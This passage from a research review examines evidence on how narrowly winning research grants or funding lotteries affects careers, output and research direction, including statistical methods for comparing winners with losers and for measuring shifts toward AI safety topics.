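The Norwegian result is fragile, though. When Adda and colleagues compared only applicants from the same year, the gain fell to 1.2 articles with a standard error of 1.9, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.5 articles to a gain of 5. Comparing within years is safer because publication counts and the odds of funding can both change over time. The researchers also lacked full records of which panel had judged each application, so they had to infer each cutoff from the grades of the funded applications, which probably made the cutoffs less accurate. Crossing an inferred cutoff raised the chance of funding by only about 23 percentage points.

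Adda and colleagues also summarise earlier cutoff studies, one of which fits the displacement explanation well. Ganguli (2017) studied an emergency programme that funded more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the end of the USSR, when other money was presumably very scarce. The grants more than doubled publications and led scientists to stay in science. Benavente and others (2012) found that grants from Chile's National Science and Technology Research Fund raised the quantity of publications but not their quality.

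Evidence is mixed on whether open or thematic calls increase research output more. At a Dutch foundation for applied research, Lanser and others (2013) found an effect on publications from thematic calls but none from a programme open to all disciplines. In Norway, open calls had the larger effect once Adda and colleagues weighted publications by journal influence. Calls for AI safety research are thematic, so a safety funder can learn little from either result about what to expect.

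### Fellowships that did not follow the scores

Jacob and Lefgren's result for fellowships is less secure than their result for R01s. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, examined F32 fellowship applications from 1996 to 2008 and interviewed staff at four NIH institutes about how they chose whom to fund. Programme officers read the whole application, judged how well it fitted the institute's priorities and defended their preferred candidates at a meeting. The institute's director or a delegate then made the final decision. A fellowship cost around $60,000, so mistakes were cheap and staff allowed themselves more freedom than they did with R01s.

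To measure how closely institutes followed the scores, Ginther and Heggeness split the data into 701 funding rounds, each covering one institute in one year. They inferred each cutoff from the number of awards, as Jacob and Lefgren had done. Institutes followed the scores exactly in 37.5% of rounds, but these rounds were mostly small and included only 10.7% of the applicants. Ginther and Heggeness then allowed for a fuzzy design, in which fewer than 10% of a round's cases were out of order. 61.5% of rounds met this criterion, but they still included fewer than half of the applicants.

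They also found that the budget varied. Institutes decide on fellowships in two to four rounds a year and can shift money between rounds and between programmes, so a round with many strong candidates may get a larger budget than a weak one.

Ginther and Heggeness conclude that researchers should use regression discontinuity cautiously when studying federal science awards. They think it works best where staff use little discretion, as with R01s, and where budgets are fixed in advance. For the fellowships, they instead recommend matching winners with similar applicants who lost.

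Their 10% limit is only a rule of thumb, since a fuzzy design can allow for exceptions to the cutoff. The moving budget is a more serious problem, because staff may have set the cutoff with particular applicants in mind.

But matching has its own problem, because it assumes that staff acted only on information in the data. Ginther and Heggeness argue that the institutes couldn't see the qualities missing from the data either. That seems inconsistent with their own interviews, which describe staff reading full applications and arguing about them. However, they also found that review scores predicted who would later win NIH research grants better than the staff's choices did, so whatever else the staff knew may not have been very informative about success.

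A cutoff study could be far more informative about research direction. When staff choose applicants for their fit with an institute's priorities, they select partly on topic. An analyst who matched winners with rejected applicants on scores, degrees and demographics would find that the winners later worked more on those priorities, and could easily mistake the staff's selection for an effect of the fellowship.

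### What a narrow win does for a career

A grant may determine whether someone keeps competing for research money, even if it doesn't change how many papers they publish. Sociologists call the tendency of early success to bring later success the Matthew effect. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) tested for it among applicants for the Veni, a €250,000 grant that the Dutch research council gives to people who have recently finished a PhD. The council funded only applicants who scored above a strict threshold. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers across competitions.

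| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for a mid-career grant from the same council | 40% | 59% |
| Won such a grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018, 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 excluding the Veni itself. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list had no such gap, so it is unlikely to reflect a general advantage of higher-ranked people. Yet the researchers found no jump at the threshold in publications, citations or the h-index, a measure that combines the two.

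Part of the advantage arose because losers chose to apply less often for mid-career grants, though most had not left academia or the country. In a rough calculation from the percentages in the table, winners' more frequent applications explain 5 of the 16 percentage points if the extra applications succeed at the losers' rate of about 25%, and 8 if they succeed at the winners' rate of about 44%. Bol and colleagues can't say whether the rest is due to the prestige of the first grant or to better proposals, which the winners had the time and money to write.

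*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. Three of the funders are Canadian, and the others are the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the Luxembourg National Research Fund and the Wellcome Trust in the UK. Most of the programmes had no hard cutoff, so the researchers estimated the score around which decisions changed from rejection to funding, and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it.

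Among all early-career applicants, 26% of winners and 15% of losers later won a later-career grant from the same funder. Close to the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference of about 3 points before rounding. Roughly three-quarters of the raw gap was therefore selection bias. The remaining 3 points are uncertain, with an estimated probability of about 9% that winners had no advantage.

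The results behind the average also differ widely between funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners and 14% of narrow losers won a later grant, but at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 38% of narrow winners and 50% of narrow losers did. Traag and colleagues think the Canadian funder may show a weaker Matthew effect partly because it offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it has turned down. For most of the funders, the difference near the threshold could easily be due to chance.

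This design is weaker than the Dutch one because it sorts people by whether they got the money, not by which side of the threshold they scored on. If panels picked the more promising of two applicants with similar scores, some selection bias remains, though the two groups looked nearly identical in age, year of PhD, earlier publications and earlier citations. Traag and colleagues could also follow people only within one funder, so a rejected applicant who moved abroad and won a grant there would count as having won nothing. This could exaggerate the advantage of early winners.

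Traag and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all applicants, including those far from the threshold. It treats each applicant's quality as a hidden variable, with review scores and citations as imperfect measures of it. For applicants of average quality, the model estimated that 36% of those with an early grant had applied again within five years, compared with 29% of those without one. An earlier grant did not raise later review scores in the main version of the model, although this result varied with the assumptions. The Matthew effect here therefore seems to come from early winners applying again more often rather than from reviewers favouring them. In the Dutch data, early winners and non-winners also differed in their success rate per application.

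*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a study of British medical researchers, similarly found that early-career grants increased later research income but made no other difference to academic output overall. However, women who won grants gained more in citations than women who did not.

### Why near misses sometimes do better later

Wang and colleagues found that junior NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding later published a larger share of hits, papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year, than those who narrowly won it. In the five years after the decision, 16.1% of the near-miss applicants' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers. The near-miss applicants' papers also averaged more citations, 32.3 to 27.0. Before the decision, the two groups had looked alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers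 checked.

The near-miss group may have done better because failure taught them something or made them work harder. Attrition could also explain the result, because the comparison covers only people who stayed active at the NIH, and a rejection makes people leave. One year after the decision, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active members than the winners, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a single near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. If the people who left would have written weaker papers, the average among those who remained would rise even if nobody had improved.

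Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out. They removed narrow winners with few hits and many papers until the same share remained in both groups. This artificially raises the winners' hit rate, but the near-miss applicants were still ahead. Among those who stayed, they also found no difference in past record between the two groups. Their instrumental-variable estimates agreed, with p-values just under 0.05, but an instrument deals with who got the grant and doesn't correct for who stayed afterwards.

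The removal test can fail when winners and near-miss applicants lose different kinds of people. Suppose each group starts with 50 strong researchers, who write two hits in every ten papers, and 50 ordinary ones, who write one. Everyone who stays writes ten papers, and the grant decision doesn't change anyone's work. Forty winners leave for reasons unrelated to their talent, such as family or a job in industry. Fifty near-miss applicants leave, all ordinary researchers who saw no future in applying again.

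| Group | Still active | Papers | Hits | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-miss applicants | 50 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Winners | 60 | 600 | 90 | 15% |
| Winners after removing 10 people without a hit | 50 | 500 | 90 | 18% |

Traag and colleagues argue that equalising how many people leave is not enough when rejection also changes who leaves. In their simulation, near-miss applicants stay ahead even after the removal, although failure makes nobody better. Their data give the argument some support. Among applicants near the threshold who applied again five years later, those rejected the first time had a citation rate 6.35 times the average for their field in the years between, compared with 3.90 for the winners. The difference disappeared when the researchers included everyone near the threshold, whether or not they had reapplied. They also found no setback effect at any funder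 among people who reapplied after ten years.

A reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* for the journal eLife pointed out that the five-year effect seems to exist at only one of the six funders, the Austrian fund FWF. In *Stepping Stone or Stumbling Block?*, FWF reports a stronger setback effect than at most other funders, but attributes it partly to selection, since the strongest near-miss applicants are the most likely to stay active and try again.

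Drop-out is therefore the better explanation for the multi-funder data. It probably explains some of the NIH result too, though nobody has shown that it explains all of it. Another eLife reviewer suggested that a change of research topic could also play a role, because many funders require early-career winners to start a new line of research, and papers in a new area may take longer to attract citations. If so, a grant that succeeded in changing someone's research direction could appear, for the first few years, to have damaged their work.

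The same problem arises when evaluators measure the share of a person's papers that concern AI safety, because people who stop publishing have no such share. If rejected applicants with a weak interest in safety leave research, the remaining ones will look unusually committed and evaluators will underestimate the grant's effect. They can avoid this by counting safety papers per original applicant, with a zero for everyone who left.

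### The end of NIH paylines

Future studies of the NIH will have fewer funding cutoffs to analyze. The NIH stopped using paylines, the scores or percentiles up to which an institute normally funded applications, starting with the January 2026 council round. About half of its institutes had used them. Institutes now consider their own priorities, the applicant's career stage and geography alongside review scores.

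Losing the official cutoff would not by itself rule out a cutoff study, since Jacob and Lefgren worked theirs out from the awards rather than relying on one published cutoff. But the method needs the chance of funding to jump at some score, and it may no longer do so. Some institutes had already moved away from strict cutoffs. Ginther and Heggeness quote a 2019 report in which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences explained that it used no strict percentile cutoff. Other institutes may keep following the scores closely out of habit, and a cutoff study could still work there.

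The new rules make it especially hard to study how grants affect the topics researchers work on. An institute that gives more weight to its priorities will select more people who already work on them, which makes a simple comparison of winners and losers less reliable. The rules also weaken the cutoff that could have corrected for this. A rule with a sharp boundary, such as a limit on years since the PhD, might provide a new cutoff, but only if nothing else that affects careers changes at the same point.

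Decades of older NIH decisions remain usable, and they become more useful as applicants' careers progress. Wang and colleagues followed people for ten years, so someone who narrowly missed an R01 in 2020 will have a comparable record in 2030. Researchers could also classify the topics of existing papers by applicants from the 1990s. They would need the NIH's permission, because its records on unsuccessful applicants are confidential. The results would apply to people near the old score cutoffs. Today's marginal applicant may be quite different, such as a researcher with a middling score whose topic an institute wants to support.

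### Where the studies agree

In countries with many funders, narrowly winning a grant has little effect on how many papers people write. Jacob and Lefgren found this for R01s, Bol and colleagues for the Veni, and Wang and colleagues for junior NIH applicants who stayed active. The studies that followed careers mostly found a larger effect on whether people keep competing for research money. In the Netherlands, narrow winners were 19 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to apply for a mid-career grant. Across the six funders, Traag and colleagues estimated that winning made applicants of average quality about 7 percentage points more likely to apply again. Keeping people in a field could matter a great deal to a funder that wants the field to grow, even if the winners who stay write no more papers than the losers who stay.

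Almost none of this work examined which topics people chose to study. Wang and colleagues came closest, testing whether changes of research direction could explain why near-miss applicants wrote more hit papers. They found only a suggestive tendency for those applicants to move into fashionable topics, which did not account for the gap. They did not test whether a grant moves its recipient towards the funder's subject, but researchers could use the same kind of comparison to test this if they classified the applicants' later papers by topic as well as counting them.

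## How do funding lotteries work, and what have they shown?

In a funding lottery, only chance separates winners from losers, so measuring the effects of funding doesn't require a cutoff study's assumptions about applicants near the line. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed partial randomisation, which they called a "modified lottery". They argued that panels can't rank good applications accurately and that bias affects who wins. Later that year, in their *Reply to "Funding by Lottery"*, they added that lotteries could help researchers learn how funding affects recipients. Funders have mostly adopted lotteries to make selection fairer or cheaper, so most of the evidence so far concerns who applies and who gets selected.

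### Where the draw takes place

The simplest design is a draw among all applications above a quality threshold. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used this design since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 over two years. The Academy's Fellows check whether each application meets the threshold, and the Academy then allocates grants at random among those that do, so an application that barely passed has the same chance as the best one (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

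New Zealand's Health Research Council began using lotteries in 2013, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025). The paper lists the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, among those that choose by lottery from proposals above a threshold. The foundation introduced its lottery in "Experiment!", a programme for risky research. *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* (Simon, 2025) describes the programme as a response to cautious, overburdened and possibly biased reviewers.

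The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when it can't tell which side of the funding line an application belongs on:

1. A statistical model turns the reviewers' scores into an estimate of each application's quality, with an interval of plausible values around it. The model allows for differences between reviewers.
2. The foundation ranks the applications by these estimates and sets a provisional funding line at the last one it could afford.
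3. It funds every application whose whole interval lies above the line and rejects every application whose whole interval lies below.
4. It draws lots for the remaining grants among the applications whose intervals contain the line.

Suppose 100 applicants compete for 30 grants. The 18 whose intervals lie entirely above the funding line receive grants, and the 54 whose intervals lie entirely below it are rejected. The other 28 enter a draw for the remaining 12 grants, so each has a 43% chance.

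The Austrian fund FWF uses judgement to create a similar middle group in 1000 Ideas, its programme for unusually risky research. According to *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), two members of the fund's board score each anonymous application, and an international jury then focuses on the most promising. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and calls others "worthy of funding". The board funds the recommended applications, then uses sealed letters to draw about the same number by lot from the worthy ones. It doesn't tell winners whether they were recommended or drawn.

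A lottery's design determines which grants an evaluator can learn about. A lottery among all fundable applications gives an average effect that includes the strongest applicants, so it can help a funder decide whether a whole programme is worthwhile. The Swiss lottery includes only applicants near the funding cutoff, so, like a cutoff study, it is most useful for deciding whether to fund slightly more or fewer applications.

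A draw can also come before peer review. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which supports new approaches to university teaching, used this design in one programme. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) reports that applicants first sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters. After checking the outlines' eligibility, the foundation drew 500 and invited those applicants to write full proposals, which went to reviewers in the usual way.

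In this design, a lottery determines who may compete, but reviewers still choose the winners, so comparing funded with unfunded applicants would reintroduce selection bias. Comparing all 500 people invited with everyone who wasn't would instead measure the effect of an invitation, which combines the effect of writing a full proposal with the effect of the grants that some invited people win.

Suppose the foundation funds 50 of the 500, and the invited group's later work moves 3 percentage points further towards a topic than that of the uninvited group. If a grant moves its recipient's work by 10 points, the 50 grants account for 1 point of the average, and writing a proposal accounts for the other 2. The foundation would have to estimate the 10-point effect separately, for example through a second draw among the good proposals. With both draws, a funder could measure the effects of applying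 and of receiving a grant in the same round.

### Letting the odds follow the scores

Giving applications equal odds discards some of what reviewers know. Goldberg and colleagues point out that a draw above a threshold can fund one application and reject another that is clearly better. They also criticise the Swiss method, proving that a funder who fully trusts a statistical model of its reviewers can always do at least as well, on average, by choosing without a draw.

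Their alternative, MERIT, is meant for funders who trust the intervals but not the exact estimates inside them. It treats every ranking that fits the intervals as possible, then sets each application's chance of winning to maximise the expected number of truly top applications funded under the least favourable of those rankings. Suppose three applications with overlapping intervals compete for one grant. If the funder picks one itself, its worst-case chance of funding the best is zero. An equal draw raises that to one in three. MERIT also requires that if one application's whole interval lies above another's, the higher one wins whenever the lower one does.

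In a later paper, *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, the same researchers (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) show that a tiny change in a score can greatly change an applicant's chance of selection when it moves the applicant into or out of the lottery pool. In one of their examples, raising one application's score by one point increases its chance from zero to one in three and reduces the chances of two rivals from one in two to one in three. In real review data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder, they found that changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

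Their remedy is to make the chance of winning rise in a straight line with the score:

p = w × score + b

The funder sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The slope w determines how much the score affects a candidate's chance, and the funder chooses b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. In their example, four candidates compete for two grants, w is 2 and b is −0.6. A candidate who scores 0.4 has a 20% chance and one who scores 0.7 has an 80% chance. The weakest candidate is certain to lose and the strongest is certain to win, so the four chances add up to 2.

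If the odds of winning rise more gradually with reviewers' scores, the lottery pool includes more people. This gives an evaluator more people to compare but makes less use of the reviewers' judgement. It also removes the sharp jump in odds that occurs when a funder gives everyone above a threshold an equal chance, which an evaluator could use in a fuzzy regression discontinuity if the funder has recorded the scores. When the odds follow the scores, winners will have better scores than losers on average, so the analysis has to correct for that.

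### Comparing winners with losers

With one draw and equal odds, the estimate is the winners' average outcome minus the losers'. Most evaluators need to combine several draws, though, because a funder holds a new one each round or draws separately for each subject. This invented example shows what can go wrong:

| | Draw A | Draw B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants in the draw | 20 | 50 |
| Winners | 10 | 5 |
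| Chance of winning | 50% | 10% |
| Winners' average outcome | 60 | 30 |
| Losers' average outcome | 50 | 20 |

Winners did 10 points better than losers in each draw. But if the evaluator pools the two draws, the 15 winners average 50 and the 55 losers average about 25.5, a gap of about 24.5. The gap is larger because two-thirds of the winners come from draw A, where everybody does well, and most of the losers come from draw B. Both draws were fair, but the evaluator introduces selection bias by ignoring which draw people were in.

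Comparing people only within their own draw avoids this. To combine the results, an evaluator can weight each winner by 1/p and each loser by 1/(1 − p), where p is that person's chance of winning. In draw A everyone gets a weight of 2. In draw B each winner gets a weight of 10 and each loser a weight of about 1.11. The weighted winners and the weighted losers then each represent 20 people from draw A and 50 from draw B. The weighted average is 38.6 for winners and 28.6 for losers, so the gap is 10 again.

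For N applicants, with W equal to 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, the estimate is:

effect = (1/N) × Σ [W × Y/p − (1 − W) × Y/(1 − p)]

The same formula works when applicants have different chances of winning. Suppose 100 applicants with low scores each have a 20% chance, and 100 with high scores have an 80% chance. Without a grant, the low scorers would average 40 points on the outcome measure and the high scorers 60, and a grant adds 10 points for either group. The raw gap between winners and losers is 22 points, because 80 of the 100 winners are high scorers. Weighting by the chance of winning reduces the gap to 10. The analysis has to leave out applicants who were certain to win or lose, because the draw provides nobody to compare them with.

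Another common method is a regression with a separate intercept for each draw. It also compares people within draws, but it gives most weight to draws that are large and have odds close to even. In the example, draw A gets a weight of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 and draw B a weight of 50 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5. The weights make no difference when the effect is the same in every draw. But if winning added 4 points in draw A and 16 in draw B, the regression would give an effect of about 9.7, while weighting by the chance of winning would give about 12.6, which is the average effect across all 70 applicants. The regression estimate is usually more precise, because it relies less on draw B's five winners.

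All of this requires the evaluator to know each applicant's real odds, which can change when money is reserved for particular applicants. For example, several subject associations help pay for the British Academy's grants. If an association's money goes only to its own subject, applicants in that subject have better odds than everyone else and belong in a separate draw.

Redrawing can also change the odds. Davies and Ingram (2025), in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a small lottery at the University of Leeds that distributed money for improving research culture. Staff checked how the result affected diversity, and their protocol let them redraw if chance had favoured a privileged group, though they didn't need to. Such a rule rules out some results, so applicants no longer have equal chances. If the funder writes down exactly which results it would reject, a computer can work out the true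 odds by repeating the whole procedure, but this isn't possible if the decision depends on whether a panel has concerns. A funder that wants balanced results can instead draw separately within groups, which keeps the odds known.

The Leeds lottery was also far too small to measure the effect of winning. Six applications entered the draw and one was funded. Even if winning had no effect, the winner would outperform all five losers one time in six, so a permutation test could not have reached the usual 5% significance threshold.

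### Winners who decline and losers who try again

Some winners turn the money down, perhaps because they have found a job or a larger grant. The evaluator should still count them as winners and compare everyone who won the draw with everyone who lost. Dropping them would leave a selected group of winners to compare with an unselected group of losers, because nobody knows which losers would also have declined. The full comparison gives the effect of being offered a grant. Dividing that effect by the difference between the shares of winners and losers who ended up with a grant, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity, gives the effect of the grant on people whose funding depended on the draw.

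If a lottery winner declines and the funder offers the place to the next name on its randomly ordered reserve list, the analysis should still count that person as a loser of the original draw who later got a grant. Counting them as a winner would make the groups depend partly on people's decisions to accept or decline.

Funders can also treat applicants who lose the draw differently from other rejected applicants. In the Austrian programme, applicants who were judged worthy but lost the draw may submit the same proposal to the next call, and since 2022 they have received about half a page of feedback. Other rejected applicants get neither. A study of this draw would therefore compare winners with people who got some encouragement and a second chance, so the grant might appear to do less than it would if losers got only a rejection letter. An evaluator should start with each person's first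 draw and treat any later win as something that happened after it, so that people who reapply are not counted several times.

### Who applies, and who gets selected

The British Academy received about 600 applications in a round before it introduced the lottery, and over 1,100 in the latest round it had counted by April 2025. It reports an increase of about 70%, although those figures work out to more than 80%. About 60% of applicants have passed the quality threshold in each round.

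Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, estimate that the Academy's switch to a lottery for its small grants brought in about 500 additional applicants a year. Because applications might have risen anyway, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the small grants with the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. Applications rose in every demographic group they examined, especially among Asian and British Asian researchers. This is fairly good evidence that the lottery changed who applied, provided that interest in small grants and in fellowships would have followed similar trends without it.

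The Academy's figures also show how a change in applicants can look like a change in selection. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 11% of awards before the lottery and 17% afterwards, but their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%. If their share of awards had grown in proportion, it would have reached about 16%. So most of the increase came from the rise in applications, and only about 1 percentage point could have come from fairer selection.

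The Volkswagen Foundation saw a similar change. Women submitted one in six of the proposals it approved before 2017, and one in four of those approved under the partly random procedure. The foundation says the later share matched women's share of all participants. These figures are evidence about who gets selected, but they can't separate the effect of the draw from other changes over the same years.

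*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the German teaching foundation moved its draw ahead of peer review, the number of women who applied rose by 10% and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. The study compared the programme before and after the change, so it can't establish that the change caused these increases. The draw itself can't have favoured women, so the additional grants must come from who applied, how reviewers judged the full proposals, how many grants there were or something else that changed in the meantime.

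Luebber and colleagues estimate that the lottery-first procedure cost 68% less than a conventional single round of peer review, counting the time of applicants, reviewers and staff. One would expect a saving of this kind when most applicants write 1,500 characters instead of a full proposal. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery-first procedure to the conventional one.

Lotteries that come after peer review don't seem to save applicants much work. Vingre and colleagues cite a survey of applicants to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, in which 75% said the lottery did not affect how long they spent on their application. Their own survey in Austria had similar results, though only 48% of unfunded applicants had known about the lottery when they applied. At the British Academy, applicants may well spend more time in total than before, because far more of them are competing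 for the grants.

None of this measures the effect of winning a grant. The British Academy's lottery is the most promising way to measure it. In 2025–26 the Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. If about 60% of applicants again passed the threshold, roughly 770 entered the draw and more than 500 lost. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years and a three-year trial was too short to show long-term results. A few such rounds would give an evaluator thousands of people to compare. The main limitation is the size of the grants, because £10,000 may pay for a useful project without changing anyone's career.

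### What the Austrian evaluation compared

1000 Ideas is the most thoroughly evaluated of these programmes. It held five calls between 2020 and 2025 and funded 107 of 1,135 applications. Vingre and colleagues surveyed applicants, interviewed people on both sides of the process and tracked applicants' publications from three years before the decision to three years after.

They measured how widely a paper's references range across scientific fields, using an index that averages 0.54 in their data. After the decision, this index rose by 0.027 more among funded applicants than among unfunded ones, with a standard error of 0.013. They found no clear effect on citations, patents or two measures of originality. Citations in policy documents rose in this comparison, but not consistently in others.

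The rise in the index may not be a causal effect of the programme, as the evaluators call it, because it comes from a difference-in-differences comparison of all funded applicants with all unfunded ones, most of whom the board or jury had rejected on merit. The two groups' records had moved in parallel before the decision, which is somewhat reassuring. But the jury was looking for unconventional proposals, which often cross disciplines, so it may have picked people who were about to start more interdisciplinary work, and their past publications wouldn't show that.

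Comparing lottery winners with lottery losers would have dealt with this, because the jury had judged both groups worthy of funding. But the evaluation's econometric analysis uses the lottery only to study who gets selected. Vingre and colleagues explain that few applications reached the draw, which limited what they could learn from it. If half of the grants came from the draw, there were only about 50 winners, and some of their projects had barely finished. Even an imprecise comparison of winners with losers would be a useful check on the larger one.

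Their conclusions about selection are also doubtful. Among applications that entered the draw, an increase of one standard deviation in the index of how interdisciplinary an applicant's record was went with a 10.5 percentage point higher chance of funding. The same increase in past citations was associated with a 15.8-point lower chance. The evaluators take this as evidence that the lottery gives more weight to novelty and less to reputation, and Vingre repeats the claim in *Funding high-risk research*.

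A fair draw can remove the connection between someone's record and their chance of funding, but it can't create one in favour of interdisciplinary researchers. The associations probably come from chance, from pooling calls with different odds, or from how the evaluators prepared the data. For example, the evaluators kept only the first successful application from anyone who had ever won a 1000 Ideas grant, so someone who lost one draw and won a later one may be missing from the losing group. Anyone comparing outcomes in this lottery should first check whether winners and losers had similar records, and adjust for any differences.

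The report also credits the programme's projects with €47.5 million in later funding, about three times what FWF spent on them. This total doesn't measure the grants' effect, since some of the researchers would have raised money without them. The later funding of people who lost the draw would give a good idea of how much the winners would have raised anyway.

### Should chance decide?

A lottery may pass over the better proposal. Sören Krach, who worked on the German study, told Times Higher Education that people often raise this objection. If 5,000 people apply and the funder draws 500, some excellent ideas will probably be among the other 4,500. Krach's colleague Finn Luebber replied that there is little evidence that other systems do better.

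Some evidence suggests that reviewers' scores contain useful information, even about work they reject. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Haining Wang (2026) compared rules for choosing among 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, to see which rule picked the papers that later attracted the most citations. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores did better than a lottery, whether the rule picked many papers or few. A funder that drew lots among everyone it would normally reject would be ignoring the information in those scores.

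This doesn't apply directly to funding lotteries. The papers were finished work, which is probably easier to judge than plans. Wang could check later citations for only about 70% of the papers. The simulated lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including the worst, whereas most funders draw only after reviewers have removed the weak applications.

Reviewers are much less reliable closer to the funding line. Wang cites a study by Graves and colleagues, who used the disagreement between reviewers in an Australian funding competition to simulate the decisions of different reviewers. Of the 620 applications that won grants, 59% lost in some of the simulations. Wang also cites a natural experiment at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, where a temporary budget increase paid for 165 grants that would normally have missed the funding line. Papers from these grants attracted about as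 many citations per dollar as papers from 458 grants that had met it, although the study was too imprecise to show that the two groups were equally good.

Choosing grants by lottery instead of by score lowers their average quality more when the scores in the pool are further apart. Suppose 20 applications compete for 10 grants, and the top ten score 4 points higher on average than the bottom ten. A lottery would fund applications that score, on average, 2 points lower than the top ten. If only half of the difference in scores reflects a real difference in quality, the funder loses an average of 1 point of quality per grant. The funder has to weigh that loss against the reviewing time a lottery saves and what it could learn from comparing winners with losers.

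A draw also can't correct biases that affect who gets into it. If reviewers are too hard on unfamiliar ideas, those ideas may never reach the pool. A draw may also change how reviewers behave. One reviewer at Leeds realised that every application they passed reduced the chances of the others, although they said this made no difference in the end. A reviewer who acted on this could protect a favourite by failing its rivals. That would make the selection less fair, but comparing winners with losers would still be valid for those who entered the draw.

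Some people object on principle to awarding public money by luck. In the Austrian survey, a minority argued that lotteries conflict with scientific excellence, the responsible use of public funds and the effort that goes into a proposal. A Leeds applicant was frustrated that a proposal with a lower score could win while theirs lost. Supporters usually reply that luck already plays a large part, because so much depends on who reviews an application, and that it is more honest to draw lots openly. Casadevall and Fang think public agencies resist lotteries because they don't want to admit that peer review can't reliably rank good applications.

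That reply is persuasive only for applications that reviewers can't tell apart. Researchers seem to draw the same distinction. According to Wang, surveyed scientists reject pure lotteries but accept a draw once peer review has removed the weak applications, and applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured randomisation by about two to one. In Austria, 81% of funded applicants considered the lottery acceptable for 1000 Ideas, compared with 57% of unfunded ones, which suggests that winning makes people more tolerant of the method. Both groups were more doubtful about using lotteries for larger, more conventional grants.

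In the same survey, some applicants thought that a grant won by lot would bring less prestige. If employers and later funders agree, lottery results may understate how much an ordinary grant helps a career, since part of the benefit comes from having been chosen. FWF doesn't tell winners how they won, which reduces this problem because nobody outside the fund can tell a lottery winner from someone the jury picked.

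## Do targeted grants change what researchers work on?

A targeted grant, such as an AI safety grant, is reserved for a topic the funder has chosen. The evidence that such grants change what researchers work on is weaker than funders might hope. In the studies so far, winners mostly either drifted back towards their old topics after a few years or moved no further towards the funder's topic than comparable researchers without targeted money. One Swedish study found that rejected applicants moved towards the funder's topic about as fast as winners, which is a problem for cutoff and lottery studies because they use rejected applicants as the comparison group.

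### Measuring research direction

The simplest measure is the share of a researcher's later papers that concern AI safety. It depends heavily on where the evaluator draws the boundary, since a method for making models follow instructions could count as safety work, product development or both. A share also hides what happened to the rest of a person's research. Suppose someone wrote two safety papers and eight capabilities papers, meaning papers on making AI systems more powerful, in the three years before a grant. The three years after it could look quite different:

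| | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the grant | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| After, if safety work replaces capabilities work | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After, if safety work comes on top | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| After, if capabilities work shrinks and nothing else changes | 2 | 2 | 50% |

A researcher who wrote no additional safety papers has a higher share of safety papers (50%) than one who wrote four more (43%). Evaluators should therefore report the numbers of safety and capabilities papers separately. A funder who thinks capabilities research is dangerous will prefer that safety work replace it rather than add to it, while a funder who only wants more safety research will have no preference.

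Evaluators can instead measure how similar someone's later papers are to the text of the funder's call, which avoids having to define safety research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, did this for NIH grants with an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. For two documents a and b, it calculates

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

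The sum runs over all topics j. λ(j, x) grows with the number of times topic j comes up in document x, and f(j) is how common the topic is in the whole literature. If two topics are equally prominent in both documents but one is 100 times rarer, the rarer topic adds 100 times as much to the score. This makes sense for finding related papers, because a shared interest in a rare virus is more informative than a shared interest in cells. But an author can also raise the score by picking up a call's specialised vocabulary. The score also measures closeness to only one call, so a grantee who moves from interpretability to testing models for deception may seem to be leaving the topic, although both are safety research.

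A third option is to check whether the person still works in the field a few years after the grant ends. This is cruder, since it treats someone who spends one day a week on safety the same as someone who spends five. But it can include people who don't publish. Work inside AI companies may never become public, so a grantee who joins a company's safety team could have no later papers. The earlier remedy for drop-out, counting zero papers for people who stop publishing, would record this grantee as a failure. Evaluators need job histories or a short survey to distinguish people who joined a safety team from people who left the field.

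### The price of a new topic

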